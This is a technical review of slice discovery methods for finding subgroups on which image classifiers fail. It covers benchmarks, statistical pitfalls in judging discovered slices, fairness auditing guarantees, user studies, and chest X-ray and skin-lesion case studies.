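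Scores for the same method on the same dataset can vary widely between papers. Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds is between 0.53 and 0.72 in *CB-SLICE*, depending on the model, but 1.00 in *GH-ESD*. One likely reason is that *CB-SLICE* resampled the validation set to match the training data, which made the known slices rare, whereas the official set has equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds. Spotlight is second best on SpotCheck but close to last on Waterbirds, so a ranking from one benchmark is weak evidence of which method will work on another.

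### Whether planted weaknesses resemble natural ones

SpotCheck plants slices by giving every member the wrong label, which is unlikely to happen to a coherent group in a real dataset. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme methods in 50 further experiments. When they flipped labels in the slices with a probability of 50%, the models learned all the planted weaknesses in 36 experiments. At 30%, the highest rate in Domino's benchmark, that number fell to 5. It fell to zero when they left the slices out of the training data, because the models handled the missing combinations of features well enough.

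This choice may affect which methods score well. A network that gives the wrong answer for one particular combination of background, square and text has to recognise that combination, so its features probably separate the planted slice from everything else. That helps methods such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which search the classifier's own features. A network that fails on a rare disease because it never learned what the disease looks like may have no such features. Domino's benchmark includes slices closer to this case, and there the classifier's own features did worst on rare and noisy-label slices in chest X-rays.

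*GH-ESD* introduces a benchmark, GESD, that starts from real failures instead. Its researchers ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on about 12,000 public images and collected the mistakes. Three computer vision researchers looked for patterns in them and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each. On the detection slices, precision depended on how far down the ranking the evaluation looked:

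| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

These figures for HiBug2 use a GPT model. With the language model that GH-ESD uses, HiBug2's precision in the top five was 0.77, almost the same as GH-ESD's. *GH-ESD* again tests its own method, on slices that its team commissioned.

The failures in GESD are natural, but its list of slices includes only patterns that three people recognised and could put into words. A method that describes failures in ordinary language, as GH-ESD does, may match such a list more easily than one that finds groups nobody thought of. The researchers also replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so a method tested on GESD never has to separate a systematic failure from the scattered errors that surround it in practice.

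### When a miss is another genuine slice

Simulated predictions avoid a problem that affects every benchmark with ordinary trained models, which can have real weaknesses that the researchers didn't plant. Suppose researchers plant a weakness on owls in a bird detector, and the detector also fails on photographs taken at dusk. A method that returns the dusk photographs has found a real and useful slice, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. Eyuboglu and colleagues give this as one reason Domino's scores were often lower with trained models than with simulated predictions. Their other reason is that trained models usually do less badly on the planted slice, which makes it harder to find. The benchmark can't show how much each contributes to the difference.

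CB-SLICE found misread 3s in MNIST-Sum that look like a real weakness, but they match neither of the two known slices, so they don't count toward the method's score.

A planted slice can also be broader than the actual weakness. Plumb and colleagues point out that a model may do badly on a planted slice only because it fails on a smaller, unlabeled group within it. If a model fails on elephants with people only when the people are riding them, a method that returns just those photographs identifies the weakness more accurately than the benchmark's label. It would still fall short on coverage if riders appear in fewer than half of the photographs of elephants with people.

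Plumb and colleagues report no false discovery rate for COCO because its labels don't show whether a returned slice that matches none of the planted ones is noise or a real weakness.

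## Whether a discovered slice reflects a real weakness

Slice discovery gives a developer a group of images, most of which the model got wrong. Without planted slices to compare against, the developer has to work out whether the model does badly on all images of that kind. A group can look convincing even when the model has no such weakness.

### Slices that contain only the failures

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the zebras in photographs that also show people. Plumb and colleagues point out that a slice discovery method could return only the 10% it misses. That slice would be coherent, since every photograph shows a zebra with a person, and the classifier's accuracy on it would be zero, so a user might conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. If it recognises 90% of other zebras too, it has no particular weakness on this group.

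Slice discovery methods are prone to this because they select for errors. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, consider it a natural result of designing algorithms to return high-error groups. The more weight a method gives to errors, the more correct predictions it leaves out of the slice.

Checking the photographs of zebras with people outside the slice would show whether the weakness is real. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 such photographs, the slice holds 100 of them, and the classifier is right on the other 900. The classifier is then right on at least 90% of them. But the dataset has no label for "zebra with a person", so someone has to find those 900 first.

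### The worst of a hundred random groups

Chance can also produce a slice that looks bad. If a model has an error rate of 10% on 5,000 test images, and the images are divided at random into 100 groups of 50, each group has five errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The worst of the 100 groups will usually have 10 or 11 errors, an error rate of 20% to 22%, although the model has no weakness on any of the groups.

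Each group has about a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more errors, so two or three of the hundred typically will. Each of those would meet the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used to define an error slice. Real methods make the problem worse because they search for high error instead of dividing the images at random.

Summary measures of the differences between groups have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that for the variance in performance between groups,

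expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups.

In the example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018. Its square root is 0.042, so the groups' error rates appear to differ by about 4 points even though the true rates are equal. Other common measures, such as the gap between the best and worst groups, are also biased upwards. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass labels in CIFAR-100, a third of the variance remained, probably mostly because of sampling.

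The bias is largest for small groups. In a widely used income dataset, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one member. Dropping small groups would reduce the bias, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise the people in them. They subtract the sampling variance instead. They also correct for the extra noise from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. On the income data, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected ones did not.

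### How precisely a small slice can be measured

A slice that makes up 1% of the 5,000 images has 50 members. If the model gets 15 of them wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) = 0.30 ± 0.13.

The true rate could be 17%, a modest weakness, or 43%, a severe one. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 320 members, which would require a dataset of about 32,000 images.

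This interval also assumes that the developer chose the slice before looking at the errors. For a random group with 11 errors, the same formula gives an interval of 10.5% to 33.5%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. A developer who picked that group because it had the highest error rate would wrongly conclude that the model underperforms on it.

### Counting the slices and splitting the data

One remedy is to require stronger evidence when a search has examined more slices. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of slices. With an overall error rate of 10% and a threshold of 0.05, a group of 50 needs this many errors to pass:

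| Slices examined | Threshold for each slice | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 14 |
| 9,920 | 0.000005 | 17 |

The last row uses 9,920 groups, the number of slices with up to three conditions on 20 yes-or-no attributes. Fifteen errors would be convincing after searching 100 groups but not after searching 9,920. The correction works for methods that go through a list of slices, like Slice Finder. It's much harder to apply to a method like Spotlight, which moves a region continuously through an embedding, so there is no obvious number of slices to divide by.

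Splitting the data avoids the need to count every group the search considered. The developer discovers slices on one part of the data, fixes the rule that defines each slice, and measures the error rate on the other part. A random group whose error rate reached 22% by luck will fall back to about 10% on new images. If the developer tests only five slices on the second part, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only those five.

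Splitting the data makes the estimate of a slice's error rate less precise. After an even split, the 1% slice has only 25 members in each half, so an observed error rate of 30% has an interval of plus or minus 18 percentage points.

A split also doesn't fix the zebra problem if the rule for assigning images to a slice depends on the model's predictions. PlaneSpot, for example, uses the classifier's confidence to form its clusters. If a developer assigned new images to them by the same rule, the slice could again contain the zebras the classifier missed and leave out the ones it recognised. To avoid this, the developer has to decide which new images belong in the slice without looking at the model's predictions for them.

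### Statistical guarantees for many groups

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a more refined way to test many groups at once. For a group G, they define the disparity as

ε(G) = E[L(f(X), Y) | (X, Y) in G] − θ,

where f is the model, L is a measure such as whether the prediction is wrong, and θ is a target such as the model's overall error rate. An auditor can use their methods to certify groups on which the model does well enough or to flag groups on which it does badly. Both need only the model's predictions on data that it didn't see in training.

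To certify groups, the auditor computes a bound on the disparity for each group in a collection, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

1. Resample the test data with replacement to make several hundred artificial test sets of the same size.
2. In each one, compute how far every group's disparity moves from its original value, and record the largest movement.
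3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest movements, and use it to set the margin of error for every group.

Estimates for very small groups shift the most and would otherwise set the margin for all the others, so the second step gives them less weight. Because the margin allows for the largest shift in the collection, the auditor can pick the worst group after seeing the results and still trust its bound. The collection has to be fixed in advance, and it can't be so flexible that it could pick out any set of examples.

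In one demonstration, a model predicted ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked this on 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input. They concluded with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

These guarantees are exact only for large samples. In simulations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 examples, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. Many acceptable groups also go uncertified, so a missing certificate is only weak evidence that the model has a weakness on that group. In one simulation, with 100 examples, the method certified 15% of the groups that met the standard, and with 1,600 it certified 74%. In another, where groups met the standard by a smaller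 margin, it certified only about 6% even with 1,600.

Flagging has a weaker guarantee than certification because a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. The guarantee controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. It does not require a full list of the model's real weaknesses because it only covers false flags that arise by chance. A flag counts as correct if the model really does worse on the group by the chosen margin, whether or not the group is coherent or useful.

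Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly rated African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Cherian and Candès looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 points above average. (They give the number of combinations as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) With the false discovery rate held at 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among African-American defendants, it mostly flagged the younger ones, an age pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

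The bounds suit groups defined by recorded attributes. When there are too many groups to list, Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, using one part to find a short list of interpretable groups and the other to flag groups from that list. They suggest finding the groups with a regression tree, but a slice discovery method could replace it.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that the results of this approach apply to one trained model, unlike those of methods that account for variation in training. A developer who retrains the model has to repeat the audit. The method also can't make up for missing data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that extremely small groups have their own problems of statistical uncertainty.

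### Why an efficient search can't promise to find every weakness

Even with unlimited data, searching every combination of attributes may take too long. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair on each attribute alone, but it accepts no black women. An auditor therefore has to check combinations, and their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

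An auditor can't demand equal treatment for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier does badly on the set of cases it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues describe this as overfitting a fairness constraint. They restrict the audit to groups with a simple definition, such as a combination of attributes or everything on one side of a line through the data.

One way to measure a violation is to multiply the group's share of the population by the gap in the model's performance. A group that makes up 1% of the data with a gap of 20 percentage points then scores 0.002, the same as a group that makes up 20% with a gap of 1 point. This weighting keeps the estimates stable, but it makes a rare, severe weakness look minor.

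With these restrictions, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each new attribute at least doubles the number of groups. The computation is the hard part. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a large violation is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when the available class may contain no perfect rule.

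A group with a large violation gives a rule for predicting the model's mistakes. Suppose a model raises a false alarm on half of all healthy patients, and on 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The group's violation score is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06. The false alarm rate outside the group must be 42.5%, so predicting a false alarm for everyone in the group and no one else is right 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, a simple rule that predicts the mistakes better than chance picks out a group with a violation, either the cases it selects or the cases it leaves out.

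Computer scientists already had strong evidence that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Auditing is hard in the same way, so under standard assumptions, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the failing groups in a reasonable time on every dataset.

Finding slices can still be feasible in practice. An auditor with 9,920 candidate slices can check them one by one, and SliceLine can find the exact best slices if its pruning rules out enough combinations. Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning algorithms often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case. Their equivalence holds for each data distribution separately, so an algorithm that can learn to predict a model's mistakes on a particular dataset can also audit the model there. They used fast regression algorithms to audit models trained on crime data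 with 18 protected attributes.

But such heuristics can't certify that a model has no weak groups. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, note that linear regression, the usual choice, offers no guarantee even in principle. They also show that auditing remains hard when the data follow a Gaussian distribution and each group lies on one side of an arbitrary flat boundary. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm for this case can guarantee even to tell whether a failing group exists.

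Hsu and colleagues found an efficient method for boundaries that pass through the centre of the data, but a group bounded this way always contains half the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover rare slices. A slice discovery method also has to find groups that a person could name, a requirement that neither hardness result includes.

### Testing a description on all the matching cases

Once a user has described a slice in words, they can look for every example that fits the description and measure the model's performance on those examples. This addresses the zebra problem because the measurement also includes the examples the model got right.

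Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built SemSlicer, a tool that helps developers check whether a suspected weakness is real. In their example, a developer notices that a classifier has marked a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic and suspects a wider problem. Searching for "muslim" and "islam" misses some relevant comments, such as one about Saudi Arabia and immigration. SemSlicer turns a description of the relevant comments into a yes-or-no question, adds a few worked examples, and has a language model answer the question for every comment in the dataset.

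Developers seem to need such help. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular projects on a site for sharing model evaluations and found that nearly all the slices relied on existing labels or simple properties such as text length. But the language model can mislabel examples, and these mistakes can hide a weakness on a rare slice, just as wrong tags on images can. Yang and colleagues accept moderately accurate slices as long as they reliably show where the model being evaluated underperforms.

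The search can also change what the description means. Deciding whether a comment about Turkey is "related to Muslims" takes judgement, and the measured error rate depends on that decision.

### How often people draw the right conclusion

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slice discovery helps people form correct hypotheses about a model. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs and didn't plant any errors, so that they could study weaknesses that arose naturally. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot, and four by drawing misclassified images at random, for a total of 60 slices.

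The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For every slice, they looked at 20 images with the model's errors marked and wrote down a group on which they thought the model underperformed. They also selected the images that belonged to the group and rated how hard the group was to describe. This produced 180 hypotheses.

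To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank images of the object by similarity to the description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample for the same object. They tested only the 136 hypotheses that had at least 15 matching images.

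| Source of slices | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images that matched, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Compared with random errors, slices from both PlaneSpot and Domino were easier for participants to describe, and the descriptions fit more of the images. But only Domino's slices led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. About half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong by this standard, as were more than a quarter of those from Domino's. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino at finding planted slices in COCO, so a method that does better on a benchmark doesn't necessarily do better at helping people understand a model.

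The standard errors suggest that about 50 of the 60 hypotheses from random errors were testable, compared with about 40 of 60 from PlaneSpot and 45 of 60 from Domino. The excluded hypotheses described groups with few matching images, which may include some of the rare weaknesses that slice discovery is supposed to find. If all of Domino's excluded hypotheses were wrong, its share of correct ones would fall from 73% to a little over half.

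### Coherence and correctness

Johnson and colleagues found little support, in slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, for researchers' frequent assumption that a slice is a success if a person can describe most of its images. The correlation between the number of images that matched a description and the size of the model's performance gap was 0.08, not statistically significant. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images matched, only 60% of the hypotheses were correct, almost the same as the 61% for the two methods overall.

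Selecting images by their errors can make a slice look like a weakness when it isn't one. If a method picks out 20 misclassified photographs of giraffes beside zebras, the description "giraffes beside zebras" fits every image, but the model may recognise most other giraffes beside zebras.

With about 85 hypotheses, though, a correlation of 0.08 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.29, so a modest association is still possible. Noise in the outcome would also make a real association look weaker. If the model is right on about half of 15 matching images, the 95% interval for its accuracy extends 25 points either way, which is more than the 20-point gap required to count a hypothesis as correct. The study shows that coherence is not enough to establish a weakness, but coherence could still be useful evidence of one.

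People also read the same slice in different ways. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. For example, all three described one slice as broccoli on pizza, but each had a different idea of where the model failed on another PlaneSpot slice. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this disagreement by discussing several hypotheses for each slice. The team would then have to test every hypothesis and correct for the number of tests.

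### Limits of the study

The participants were 15 students, and all the results come from a single model and ordinary photographs. A radiologist might describe a slice of X-rays more accurately than a student describes a slice of broccoli photographs, or might notice different features. The hypotheses are also not independent, because three people looked at each slice and each person wrote twelve hypotheses. The number of slices, twenty per method, may therefore be a better measure of the study's size than the number of hypotheses.

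Checking the hypotheses was also difficult because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures highest. The model recognised broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli images but in 88% of the 100 that best matched "a photo of broccoli". For skis, the rate fell from 74% to 62%. The researchers therefore compared each group with another sample retrieved by CLIP, rather than with all images of the object.

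They also tried retrieving images that fit the hypothesis better than they fit the plain name of the object. In a small test with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on the matching images was 30% with this method and 47% with the original one. This 17-point difference is nearly as large as the gap they required for a correct hypothesis. The study's main findings held with every version they tried, but whether any single hypothesis counted as correct could easily depend on how they retrieved the images.

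Several participants wanted to see more than 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to test a description while writing it. Johnson and colleagues propose tools for retrieving such images, and suggest that the tools look for counterexamples. If a user suspects that a model fails on giraffes beside zebras, a few pictures of giraffes beside zebras that the model got right would be more informative than another page of errors.

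### Later user studies

More recent evidence on how people use these tools is thinner. *HiBug2* reports a study in which four machine learning practitioners compared the tool with its predecessor, HiBug, on images of bears. All four preferred HiBug2 for the coherence of its slices, the range of attributes, the usefulness of the results and the overall experience. The researchers judged usefulness partly by whether a slice matched the participants' expectations of where the model would fail, so a slice could score well by confirming a mistaken belief. The study didn't measure how many of the participants' conclusions were correct.

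*VISLIX* (2025) describes an interface in which experts examined and revised slices from a car detector. The experts agreed that one slice mostly contained errors at an airport. One noticed that some of these errors were labelling mistakes, in which the detector had found a real car that the annotator had missed. Another broadened a description from "red bus" to "bus" after searching for similar errors. Both corrections would have been harder to make with a fixed list of slices.

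The interface also lets users test their own ideas, but this can bring the selection problem back. One expert searched for cars in snowy weather and adjusted a slider until the slice included five false detections and eight missed cars. On this slice, only 3 of the detector's 8 detections were correct (38%), and it found 3 of the 11 cars (27%). With so few cars, the 95% interval for the true rate at which it finds them runs from about 10% to 57%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the expert set the slice's boundary while looking at the errors.

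## Slice discovery on medical images when the true subclasses are unknown

When researchers use routine medical data and haven't deliberately built a weakness into the model, they can check discovered groups only against what the records contain, such as a patient's age or the direction of the X-ray beam. They have used slice discovery on such data to explain known gaps in performance and to look for gaps that the records don't show.

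### A gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers do better on one sex than the other for several diseases, even with equal numbers of men and women in the training data. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used slice discovery to look for the cause. They compressed the classifier's features to 128 numbers with an extra layer trained to predict the disease, then clustered patients with and without the disease separately.

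They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0). A sick patient contributes 0.81 if the predicted probability is 0.1, and 0.01 if it is 0.9. To keep a small cluster from ranking worst by luck, they resampled each cluster many times and chose the one that scored badly even in its most favourable resamples.

For pneumothorax, the results suggested that the classifier relied on chest drains, the shortcut that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found by hand. It did worse on collapsed lungs without a drain and on patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. (One sentence about the worst clusters gives the opposite pattern, but it conflicts with the paper's other results and is probably a mistake.) In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women,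 so a classifier that relies on drains would raise more false alarms among the men. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains, the AUC difference between the sexes was no longer significant (p > 0.1, compared with p < 0.001 before).

Drains therefore probably account for much of the gap, but a difference that isn't significant can still be real. The p-values also seem to come from ten random splits of the same data, which makes them weak evidence about new patients. The drain labels came partly from non-experts. By these labels, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women with a collapsed lung in the CXR14 images had drains, far below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported.

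The same method suggested a new shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. After noticing heart-monitor (ECG) cables in some clusters, the researchers labelled 100 images from each of four clusters. The table gives the share with cables.

| Patients | Worst cluster | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The classifier seems to treat the cables as a sign of disease. Slice discovery saved labour here because 400 labels were enough to show the pattern. But Olesen and colleagues don't report balancing the cables between men and women, as they did the drains, so the cables are only a possible explanation for the gap in atelectasis.

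### Domino without the true labels

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discovered groups reveal larger differences in performance than recorded attributes do. They removed the true label from Domino's mixture model, leaving the image's embedding and the classifier's prediction. They fitted 15 groups on validation images, assigned test images to those groups, and measured the classifier's accuracy in each group. A hospital could use this version to assign a new patient to a group before diagnosis, but it would still need diagnoses to measure the group's accuracy.

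The first experiment used chest X-rays with two added artefacts, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in the corner. The classifier had to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. In the most biased version, each artefact appeared in 80% of the training images with cardiomegaly and 20% of those without it. Having both artefacts raises the odds of cardiomegaly by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16, while having only one leaves the odds unchanged.

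Bissoto and colleagues treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. In the test images, both artefacts were unrelated to the disease, and the four combinations were equally common. If the artefacts affect the classifier equally, comparing images with and without lines shows only half of the accuracy gap between images with both artefacts and images with neither. The discovered groups showed the larger gap, although the discovery method was given no information about the artefacts. This is a fairly easy test, because the artefacts are conspicuous and training strongly favoured a classifier that used them.

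The researchers then searched unaltered images from two collections, CheXpert Plus (22,281 test X-rays) and SLICE-3D (68,496 test photographs of skin lesions). On the X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some discovered groups and near 90% in most. It varied less between groups defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex.

Part of that contrast may come from how the comparison was made. For the recorded attributes, each image's score was the average accuracy of all the groups it belonged to. An image in a group with 60% accuracy for one attribute and groups with 90% accuracy for 19 others would score 88.5%.

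In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) later reported results for each X-ray group separately and added the significance tests that a reviewer had found missing from Bissoto and colleagues' 2025 paper. Without averaging, accuracy still varied more across the discovered groups (0.61 to 0.92) than across the recorded ones (0.80 to 0.94). The discovered groups held between 223 and 4,354 images each. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy differed significantly from the rest of the data in 11 of 15 discovered groups and 8 of 17 recorded ones.

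### Groups formed by the classifier's own answers

The worst group in the follow-up consists mainly of images that the classifier marked positive. The table compares it with three other discovered groups and the whole test set.

| Group and its main characteristics | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5: positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
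| A10: positive predictions, pacemakers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A11: negative predictions | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| A0: men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

If a group contained only positive predictions, its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero, however good the classifier was. A5 is close to this because the classifier labels nearly all of its patients positive. About 61% of them have cardiomegaly, so the classifier is right about 61% of the time.

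The classifier's positive predictions overall are about as reliable as those in A5. The figures for the whole test set imply that about 15% of the images show cardiomegaly and that about 58% of all positive predictions are correct (between 51% and 64%, allowing for rounding). A5 could therefore be just a large sample of the classifier's positive predictions, rather than evidence of a weakness on a particular kind of patient.

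Bissoto and colleagues argue that prevalence alone can't explain the differences between groups, because sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't depend on how common the disease is. They are right, but all three measures do depend on selection by the classifier's output. Even the AUC falls when a group contains only high-scoring images, because the group excludes the healthy patients who were easiest to recognise. A5 is the only group with a significant difference in AUC.

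A10 is more informative. Its AUC is about the same as the overall figure, but manual inspection found pacemakers in many of its images, which suggests that the classifier may use them as a shortcut.

### The skin-lesion group with 5% accuracy

The most striking group in the 2025 paper came from SLICE-3D. It had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier was right on only 5% of the 738 lesions. Calling every lesion benign would have been right 97.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for calling them all malignant.

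An accuracy of 5% on 738 lesions means about 37 correct answers, or at most 40 allowing for rounding, so the model made at least 698 errors. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so at least 681 of those errors were false alarms on the 721 benign lesions.

The mixture model seems to have collected these lesions mainly because of their predicted label. The paper does not report this as a finding, but several results support the inference. Bissoto and colleagues set γ, the weight on the prediction, to 50 for skin lesions, compared with 10 for X-rays. Suppose one component gives the prediction "malignant" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. For a lesion that the classifier confidently calls malignant, the prediction then multiplies the odds of the first component over the second by 9⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If the embedding has 128 coordinates, as it usually does in Domino, each would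 have to shift the odds towards the second component by a factor of about 2.4 to cancel this out.

The discovered groups also matched the recorded colour and size of the lesions well, but groups defined directly by those attributes had smaller gaps. Something other than colour and size must have produced the larger gaps, probably the predicted label.

Low accuracy among positive predictions is normal when a disease is rare. Suppose one lesion in 1,000 is malignant and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 100,000 lesions it finds 90 cancers and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions are correct. A method that collected those predictions would return a group with this low accuracy even if the classifier did equally well on every kind of lesion.

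Three checks would test the inference:

1. Measure the accuracy of all positive predictions in the test set. If it is also about 5%, the group's low accuracy reveals nothing new.
2. Fit the mixture again with γ = 0 and see whether the same lesions still fall together.
3. Find all benign lesions that resemble the group, including those the classifier got right, and compare their false-alarm rate with the rate for other benign lesions.

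If the rate in the third check is much higher, the classifier has a real weakness on lesions of that kind. A dermatologist should also look at the images, because some of the labels may be wrong. Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) explain in *The SLICE-3D dataset* that lesions without a reported biopsy count as benign based on clinical evaluation.

### What the discovered groups have in common

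In the 2025 study, the X-ray groups did not correspond closely to age, sex or ethnicity. The follow-up profiled each group by the recorded attributes that were unusually common or rare in it, keeping only associations that were statistically significant and above a minimum size. The strongest associations were with how staff took the image, such as from the front or the side. Sex had a mild influence on five of the 15 groups.

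The records do not account for some of the differences in sensitivity between groups. For example, groups A4 and A14 both contained many patients with support devices such as tubes, but their sensitivities were 0.39 and 0.15.

General CLIP revealed gaps about as large as those from BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text. With either embedding, the worst X-ray group had an accuracy of 0.61 and consisted of positive predictions. This similarity is weak evidence that CLIP represents X-rays well, because both versions used the same predictions. A reviewer of the 2025 paper also noted that similar gaps don't show that two embeddings find the same groups. The groups' profiles differed, with four of the BiomedCLIP groups and none of the CLIP groups associated with lung diseases.

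### CAPRA: estimating missing attributes from the image

When a hospital's records lack an attribute, a network may be able to estimate it from the image. CAPRA, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in July 2026, does this for a fixed list of attributes, such as age group, sex, camera and image quality. It needs a small set of images with recorded attributes to correct the estimates. For each attribute, the corrected probabilities are

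q = (1 − λ) × softmax(s / τ) + λ × C.

Here, s contains the network's raw scores, τ adjusts its confidence, and C records how often each prediction was right or wrong on the small set. Suppose the network gives an image a 95% probability of poor quality, but only 70% of such predictions were correct. With λ = 0.3, the corrected probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.875. CAPRA then gives the most weight to attributes that it can estimate reliably and on which the disease classifier's performance varies.

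Li and colleagues compared the resulting groups with groups based on the true records. The two agreed for 83.3% of retinal photographs, 81.7% of skin lesions and 70.5% of chest X-rays, on whichever attribute mattered most for each. Clusters based on the image alone agreed for 37.6%, 29.1% and 72.2%, so CAPRA had no advantage on X-rays. The gap in performance between groups, in percentage points, also depended on how the groups were formed:

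| Images | True records | CAPRA | Image-only clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 4.9 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Skin | 33.4 | 10.8 | 51.0 |
| Chest | 6.3 | 22.5 | 81.3 |

Li and colleagues count a smaller gap as better in this comparison, while Bissoto and colleagues prefer a larger one. Neither is right in general, because an audit should report the gap that exists. CAPRA came closer to the true gap than image-only clusters did for retinal and chest images, but on skin lesions it missed about two thirds of the gap, which could falsely reassure a developer.

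CAPRA can also guide retraining. When Li and colleagues combined it with five training methods on three datasets, accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was a method that already did well on chest X-rays. Most of the benefit on retinal images came from having recorded attributes for 2% to 5% of the data. CAPRA can't find a weakness that depends on an attribute missing from its list.

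### Clustering X-rays by their frequencies

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that embeddings can hide the cause of a failure. Training encourages a network to ignore differences in how images were taken. If its features no longer contain those differences, clustering the features can't reveal them.

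Halimi and colleagues at the company AZmed therefore cluster the images without a neural network. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail and noise. The researchers average the strength of the waves at each level of detail to turn each image into a single curve, then group images whose curves have similar shapes. Differences in sharpness or sensor noise change the curve's shape, but an overall change in signal strength does not.

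Researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on X-rays from three other collections. When all the test images were pooled, the AUC varied more between frequency clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and class proportions, in some cases almost twice as much. Comparing the clusters with random groups accounts for the variation that small groups show by chance.

For fluid around the lungs in the CXR14 images, the worst slice had an AUC of 0.645, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 for groups based on age, sex and view. But 0.645 matches the AUC implied for the study's "outliers" category, which pools all clusters of fewer than ten images. Its images probably have unusual frequency curves, but not necessarily similar ones, so the slice may not be coherent.

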